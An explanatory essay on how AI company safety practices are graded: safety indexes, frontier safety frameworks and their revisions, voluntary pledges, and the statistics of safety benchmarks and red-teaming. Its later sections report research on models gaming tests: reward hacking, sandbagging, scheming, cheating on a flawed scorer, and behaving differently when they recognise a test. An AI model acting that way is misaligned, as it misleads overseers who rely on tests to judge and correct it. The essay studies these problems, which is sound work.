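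This finding is worded more broadly than its evidence supports, and much of that evidence concerns lobbying. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's lack of cooperation on policy. They noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety law, and that xAI was silent on most policy questions apart from Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier bill. The criticism is fair, but a company can lobby against a law and still test its models carefully. The finding is also a judgement about three companies, and nobody measured how often companies in general put their commitments into practice.

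The whistleblowing indicators provide more direct evidence because they let reviewers compare a company's policy with what it did afterwards. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy got reasonable marks for quality, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

The index gives companies some credit for pledges. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework, but their scores for safety frameworks rose a little because they had signed relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as generic.

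### Other scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford began in 2023, is narrower because it scores companies only on what they disclose. Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Disclosure bias is not a problem when the index is read as a measure of transparency, but a high score like IBM's is very little evidence that a company's models are safe.

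AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, looks at how leading companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it in September 2025, before Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released the models that the Summer 2026 index assesses. An old grade can mislead people about a company that has since changed its models and rules.

These projects also share evidence. The institute takes some of its information on safety research from AI Lab Watch and its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks. So if two scorecards rank the same company first, they are not fully independent evidence for that ranking.

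The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, scores how models behave rather than what companies publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker's 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The seven best models on this test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two companies in the AI Safety Index, so on this measure better grades for practices went with better behaviour.

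Google DeepMind fits the pattern less well. It came third in the index, far ahead of xAI, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7. However, a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. A single grade for a company can't capture differences this large between its models. The models in the tracker are also newer than those in the index, and there are too few companies to establish a correlation.

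### Scorecards as pressure

A scorecard can be useful without predicting accidents if it embarrasses companies into doing better. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top". Five companies took part in the survey for the December edition of the AI Safety Index, and Cumming (2025) called their participation a "win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Their answers gave reviewers information that the companies had not published before.

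It is hard to tell how much the grades pressure companies. Five companies again answered the survey in 2026, but xAI, which had answered in December, did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which is the kind of response the institute wants. But several companies updated their frameworks around this time because legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, so Meta might have done the same without the index.

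Pressure can also encourage companies to do whatever raises their grade with the least effort. The website for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". One is to publish a whistleblowing policy, though Meta's record shows that a policy may mean little by itself. Other recommendations would be harder to satisfy just by publishing a document. For instance, the institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

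Companies can also reject the criteria. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral many times but the company had not answered the survey.

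Mistral has a point about some indicators. A developer can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, and the indicator on fine-tuning counts against any company that releases its best model without protection against tampering. But another indicator, whether people can run a powerful model privately, favours open models. Mistral could also publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy while keeping its models open, but it has neither.

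A company can release its best model openly and still get good benchmark results. Mistral and Z.ai both release their best models openly, but Mistral had the lowest AIR-Bench score, 0.40, and Z.ai had the highest, 0.94. However, Z.ai's score is for the model as released, and anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

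## Frontier safety frameworks and company pledges

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Readers can easily check whether a company has published one, because the document is online. But companies revise their frameworks often, and a company that drops an important promise still counts as having a framework.

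### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve by December 2025.

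Twelve of the 20 signatories (60 per cent) had published a framework, but this figure depends on what counts as one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the share to 70 per cent. METR counts Cohere, although Cohere's framework has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and deals largely with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

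METR looked for nine elements in the twelve documents. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven aim to ensure that their tests reveal a model's full capabilities.

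### Scoring the documents

Six of the twelve companies have all nine elements on METR's checklist, so it can't distinguish between them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, uses 65 more demanding criteria and compares the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. SaferAI is the non-profit whose ratings the Future of Life Institute uses in its index.

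Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 per cent, with less credit for "we may" than for "we will". On outside audits, for example, the technology company G42 got 90 per cent because it promises yearly checks on whether it is following its framework, while Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for saying it might involve outside experts.

Here are the results of the latest version next to the number of METR's elements that each company has:

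| Company | METR's elements (out of 9) | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Companies with more elements generally score higher, but the six companies with all nine elements range from 18 to 34 per cent. The median for all twelve companies is 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would get 54 per cent, so companies could raise their scores a great deal by copying each other.

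Companies would gain most from copying each other's provisions on governance, where the best existing provisions would together score 75 per cent and the median score is 20. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and internal auditors. For risk analysis, even the best provisions would together score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate in terms that an outsider could check. Nine of the twelve scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified.

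These scores rate documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to be useful or hired auditors who lacked the necessary expertise. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

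On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the most capable models scored best. These companies may have found better ways to manage risk. They may also find ambitious promises easier to make because they are under less pressure to carry them out. If so, a strong framework could be a sign that a company doesn't expect to need it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the typical framework's score to 54 per cent could substantially improve safety, but they acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks go with lower risk, which they did not test.

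### The White House commitments of 2023

A study of an earlier set of pledges examines more directly what companies did. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights and reporting what their systems can and can't do. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

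In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence for it in the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 54 per cent. These results are now almost two years old and don't cover later models or policy changes.

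Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen at zero. But companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard against theft, and some largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing any evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The AI Safety Index has the same disclosure bias.

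The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. It covered what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies made their commitments in July of that year, so a company could get a point for something it had done before it made its pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, got the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. They are large companies at the centre of the public debate, and might have published just as much about their safety work without the White House's involvement.

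The White House study gives full credit for meeting fairly general promises, while the SaferAI study compares detailed policies with the practices of the nuclear industry. OpenAI got 83 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. Because the standards differ, the average of 54 per cent doesn't mean that companies behave better than their frameworks suggest.

### Revisions that leave the answer at yes

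Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working on their assessment. Some of the promises became weaker:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
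| Google DeepMind: who decides | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: the written case that a model is safe | The company will update it | The company may update it if it considers this necessary |
| xAI: outside testing | External teams will test the safeguards | xAI may show external teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI: contact with law enforcement | Notify immediately | "May notify" |

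xAI's earlier draft, from February 2025, also contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI published the final version in August without those thresholds. METR's comparison still lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, and quotes a passage about thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

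The sequence looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. A company may also remove thresholds because it finds they were badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public documents while improving its internal work. They found no clear justification for the changes at either company, so outsiders can't tell why the changes were made.

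Google DeepMind also added a provision that allows it to consider how much risk its model would add to the risk from competitors' models. If a rival has already released a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, an equally capable model from Google DeepMind may add little danger, because the novice could have used the rival's. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but every company can reason the same way about its competitors' models. Each release then makes the next one easier to justify, and the total risk can become very high without any company breaking its own rules.

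Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company can't reduce the risk. But the threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which depends on what other models can do. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous level of capability, but its leaders make the final decisions and may accept the risk that remains. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk, but the current version does not.

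The Frontier Model Forum defends flexible standards by arguing that a company with fixed ones could fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions. METR's comparison still lists all these companies as having conditions for halting development, but it gives the same "yes" to a firm promise to stop and to one with several exceptions.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the most widely discussed change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A yes-or-no indicator of whether the company has a policy would be "yes" for all nine.

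If a model reached a certain level of capability, the original policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a later version dropped this financial promise but kept the promise to pause.

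Anthropic had already made smaller changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it decided that this level did not have to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a clever prompt than through theft. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements had been "changed somewhat when inconvenient". The facts fit both readings, since a convenient change can also have a good reason.

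Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
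- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. A report from the research organisation RAND considered the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will no longer be able to do useful safety research. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument depends on Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its competitors, and any of them could make the same claim.

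Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two commitments to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with careless competitors, where Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause. Yet that is when a pause would hurt it most and the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

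The definition of "highly capable" therefore matters, and Anthropic has adjusted it twice since February. The July version makes clear that the second part of the definition applies only if AI progress as a whole accelerates. If AI tools made research three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grew and the overall pace stayed the same, the second part would not apply.

### How firm the old promise was

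People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, partly because the old promise was less firm than it seemed. The previous version already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy. He also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

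A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that Anthropic employees had used this same image more than a dozen times to explain that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Karnofsky's concession. If it is right, the employees understood the promise differently from how Anthropic had written it, and someone who asked them about the policy would have been more confident of a pause than someone who read the exceptions.

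Version 3.0 also strengthens the disclosure rules. Anthropic must now publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must say so, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also published its reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Google DeepMind and xAI, which revised their frameworks without explanation.

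Forecasters have less reason than before February to be confident that Anthropic will stop in an emergency, but they can expect more early information about dangerous models. Knowing only that a framework exists doesn't help predict either. Even a score can hide the change if better reporting makes up for the weaker pause commitment, and Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework in the July 2026 AI Safety Index.

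### Confidence in the list of dangers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to the whole approach of these documents. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though the series gives only the views of the named authors. They argue as follows:

1. Developers are building systems whose abilities they can't predict, so they don't know how bad the worst outcome could be.
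2. Their frameworks list the dangers they can foresee, along with tests to detect them.
3. The list is probably incomplete, and the tests can miss things. A test shows that a model can do at least a certain amount, not that it can't do more, and a capable model might deliberately underperform.
4. A company that goes ahead after checking only its list therefore acts as if the risk from everything else were small enough to ignore.
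5. None of the companies provides evidence for this, or even a process for estimating it.

A framework that covers only the dangers a company has identified can miss most of the risk. Suppose a company identifies five ways in which its model could cause a catastrophe and reduces the probability of each to 0.1 per cent, for a total of about 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that nobody thought of, the overall risk is about 2.5 per cent, and four-fifths of it lies outside the framework. Better safeguards against the five known dangers could reduce the overall risk only to about 2 per cent.

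Collman and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's policy. The company left out the risk of extremely persuasive AI because it did not yet understand that risk well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left out posed a substantial risk. A poor understanding of a danger is not good evidence that the danger is small. The Texas City refinery's hazard analysis had a similar gap.

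Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities for known and unknown dangers, even if the numbers are guesses, and they point out that NASA often publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA knows much more about how rockets fail than anyone knows about how a future AI system might. If a company guessed 2 per cent for unknown dangers, people who don't read the footnotes could mistake the figure for a measurement. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess at least lets others see what the company believes and argue with it. This is a convincing argument for openness, but it doesn't make the guess useful for prediction.

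An incomplete framework is weaker evidence that a company is overconfident. The company might leave out probabilities because its lawyers advise it to, or because it doesn't know them. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid an honest estimate because it would show that they ought to stop, but the frameworks can't prove a motive. The article reviews versions from December 2023 to March 2025. Anthropic's newer policy partly meets their request, since it includes an assessment of overall risk and an explanation of why the benefits justify that risk, but it still doesn't require a numerical estimate.

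Their criticism of the content is better supported, because the SaferAI study used a different method and found the same gaps in twelve frameworks. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a company with a detailed framework has accounted for most of the risk.

### Checking conduct against a vague rule

Even a poor framework can help outsiders hold a company to account. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders could point to a broken promise only because xAI had published its commitment.

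This works only where the wording is definite. A company can break a promise to notify the police immediately, but not a statement that it "may notify" them. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem for outsiders who want to check on a company than for a company that wants to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to developing methods than to outside checks.

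California's SB 53 makes such promises legally binding. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make weaker ones, since a company can avoid a fine by replacing "will" with "may" in its framework.

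The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more emphasis on what safety frameworks contain. Companies that sign it have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Five leading companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute thought these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

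Whether a company has published a framework will become less useful for comparing companies, because these laws will require every large developer to publish one. Reported checklist use was similarly uniform across Ontario's hospitals.

### Review by outsiders

Outside audits could show whether companies do what their frameworks promise. Responsible Care's members in the 1990s did not have to prove to anyone that they kept their promises. Of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study, only G42 and Anthropic firmly promised regular outside reviews of whether they were following their frameworks. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of the framework as a whole. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

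Anthropic has since gone further on this last point. Under Version 3.4, outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and must not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They see a nearly unredacted version and have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, the conclusions and what Anthropic withheld from the public. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review itself.

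Such a review is compulsory, however, only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's models did not meet this standard in February 2026, though the company was already running trial reviews. It describes the process as an experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

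Anthropic's other outside check happens about once a year, regardless of its models' capabilities. A third party reviews whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without assessing whether the models were safe.

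## Safety tests of AI models as signs of future harm

Running a safety test is a practice, and the score serves as a prediction of how the model will behave when people use it. A company can therefore pass a review of its procedures, like Anthropic's, even if its test scores predict very little about that behavior.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only for well-understood dangers, with questions chosen in advance to trigger them. Another 33 search for new forms of a known danger, and two look for dangers that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 state which risks they leave out. Safety frameworks have the same gap in their coverage of unfamiliar dangers, so a company that relies on these benchmarks to check its framework will probably miss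 many of the same dangers in both.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79 per cent) mainly or only count passes and failures. A model that insults a user and one that helps a user make a poison could then get the same score. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Their most serious charge is that nobody has calibrated the scores against harm in the world. Halving a model's toxicity score, for example, doesn't necessarily halve the harm that toxic answers cause. As a first step, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, with refusal rates from a benchmark and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their published results for violence and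 sexual content do not follow from their own formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their inputs:

| Category | Requests refused in the benchmark | Such requests per 100,000 | Answered per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it would answer about six times as many sexual requests because people make them much more often. The number of requests answered is more useful to a forecaster than the refusal rate, but it doesn't measure harm, because most answers hurt nobody and one answer about a weapon could matter more than all the rest. This estimate also holds only if the model refuses real requests as often as those in the benchmark.

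### Scores that rise with capability

Researchers found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general. For example, a model that knows more facts may do better on a test of truthfulness even if its developer did no extra safety work. The researchers called it "safetywashing" when a company presents such a rise as progress on safety.

A truthfulness score that correlates with capability can still be accurate, and users benefit if the model really does give fewer false answers. But the score can't show what the developer's safety work achieved, and it can rise while the danger grows. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the far more capable GPT-5, which contains enough knowledge to help with weapon design. A forecast based only on truthfulness would miss that new danger.

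*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring the danger more directly, through trials of how much a model helps people do harmful things, or "harmful capability uplift". Some participants use only ordinary tools such as a search engine, others work with the model, and the model also attempts the task by itself. Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 4 per cent succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is 5.

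This ratio depends heavily on how often participants succeed without the model. If half of them do, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if everyone succeeds with the model. A forecaster therefore needs both success rates.

The participants also can't build real weapons, so researchers must give them a safer task and assume that performance on it predicts performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence for this assumption and suggest, as an example, that a safe task should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in performance on similar tasks. In drug trials, by contrast, statisticians want a surrogate to explain nearly all the variation between treatment effects.

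Vaccaro and colleagues found that the existing uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had samples that were too small, lacked control groups or used methods that don't allow comparison. Because such trials are slow, the researchers suggest using benchmark scores to predict uplift and running human trials only as spot checks. This would give benchmarks a tested link to uplift, which is a closer measure of harm, as long as the link holds from one generation of models to the next.

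### What a clean run proves

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful in order to find its weaknesses. Suppose they send it 520 harmful requests, the number in a public test set called AdvBench, and get no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what this clean run is worth. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of such requests or to only 0.5 per cent:

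1. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a clean run is 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.
2. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, it is 0.995⁵²⁰, or about 7.4 per cent.
3. A clean run is therefore about 14 times as likely at the lower rate.
4. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of about 7 per cent.

Kaur expresses this factor of 14 as 3.78 bits of evidence (one bit doubles the odds). A single harmful answer among the 520 would give 2.77 bits, which is weaker evidence than the clean run but still favours the lower rate. We would expect about five harmful answers from a model with the higher rate and two or three from a model with the lower one, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected in either case and closer to the lower rate.

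The picture changes when harmful answers are rarer. This table starts from even odds each time and shows the probability of the higher rate after the test:

| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | After a clean run of 520 | After one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

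A test that finds no harmful responses provides almost no evidence about the rarest harms, and adding more requests helps only up to a point. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 requests without a harmful response can't halve the odds of that rate. Kaur thinks companies would need other kinds of evidence if models help with biological or chemical weapons this rarely, but doesn't claim that they do, because nobody has reliable figures.

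Kaur accepts that safety benchmarks have problems like these but rejects some critics' conclusion that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Small drug trials once missed serious side effects, and medicine responded by requiring larger and better trials and limiting the conclusions that could be drawn from each one. For an AI model with a suspected harm rate of 1 per cent, 138 requests with no harmful response are enough to halve the odds, and 458 cut them to a tenth.

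This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all testing, but the arithmetic covers only one of Kaur's three conditions for a useful test, that it be large enough. The test must also resemble real use, and a pass must reflect how the model behaves in general, not just that it has learned to pass. A clean run of 520 unrealistic requests could fail both of these conditions. A rate of 0.5 per cent may also be unacceptable, because a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day would then give 500 harmful answers.

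Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Kaur gives an example, with invented percentages, in which a red team would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, that single failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, about as much as a clean run of 4,400 fixed requests when the suspected rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed against 90 per cent of safe models, its failure provides no evidence. To find the real percentages, a team would have to try its methods on models it already knew to be safe or unsafe, and few developers could provide a convincing set of those.

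### When a model recognises a test

Kaur's calculation treats the 520 answers as roughly independent. If a model detects that it is being tested and responds more cautiously throughout, the answers are closer to a single observation, and more requests would add little evidence.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Half came from each. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, which suggests that some of them may behave in real use as if they were being tested.

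A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a change in its score hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training meant to stop models from secretly withholding or distorting information. In tests, the rate of this behaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for another. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. The true reduction could therefore be much smaller than the roughly thirtyfold reduction measured.

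Newer models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic examines a model's internals during a test for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this influences an important choice. It found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

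cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters more than the 43 per cent itself. Suppose Anthropic finds ten cases of misbehaviour in 1,000 transcripts, all of them among the 570 in which awareness had no influence. The rate is 1 per cent overall and about 1.8 per cent among those 570. If the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike, the test understates misbehaviour by less than half. But a model might recognise tests most easily in the most dangerous scenarios, and then the 570 would be a poor guide to the rest.

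Models' awareness of being tested also affects tests of what they can do. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test. A model that sandbags on a test of hacking skills could falsely reassure its developer. Anthropic also thinks that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect.

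### Tests compared with real use

OpenAI found that models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use, although the obvious worry is the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in the test with the same models in similar situations drawn from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measures whether a model respects a warning it comes across during a long task.

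Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. This makes some sense, because a model that suspects an attacker planted the warning has a reason to ignore it. Its failure would then reflect a mistake about the situation rather than indifference to warnings.

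Those figures alone can't show that the wrong guess caused the failure, since harder tasks might cause both. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect the score. The size of the gap is less certain, because there were only six models and the test situations only approximately matched the real ones.

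In a later post, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company adds that models with better scores in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore be useful for ranking models and give badly wrong estimates of how often each one fails. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Warnings ignored in the test | Warnings ignored in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
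| C | 40% | 15% |

The test is a sound basis for choosing model C, but using it to estimate how many warnings the models will ignore gives a figure about two and a half times too high. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the estimates for OpenAI's models, because the size of the error varied so much between them.

Another company's model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is what people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when told in the instructions that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same addition made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

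Fable 5.2 also cheated least across peralice's whole benchmark, in about 10 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak scoring about as much as an earlier Anthropic model does. If so, the benchmark made it look much more honest than it was. peralice did this work in a couple of days, chose the task with the most revealing change and calls the results very tentative. They justify a proper experiment but are weak evidence about Anthropic's models in general.

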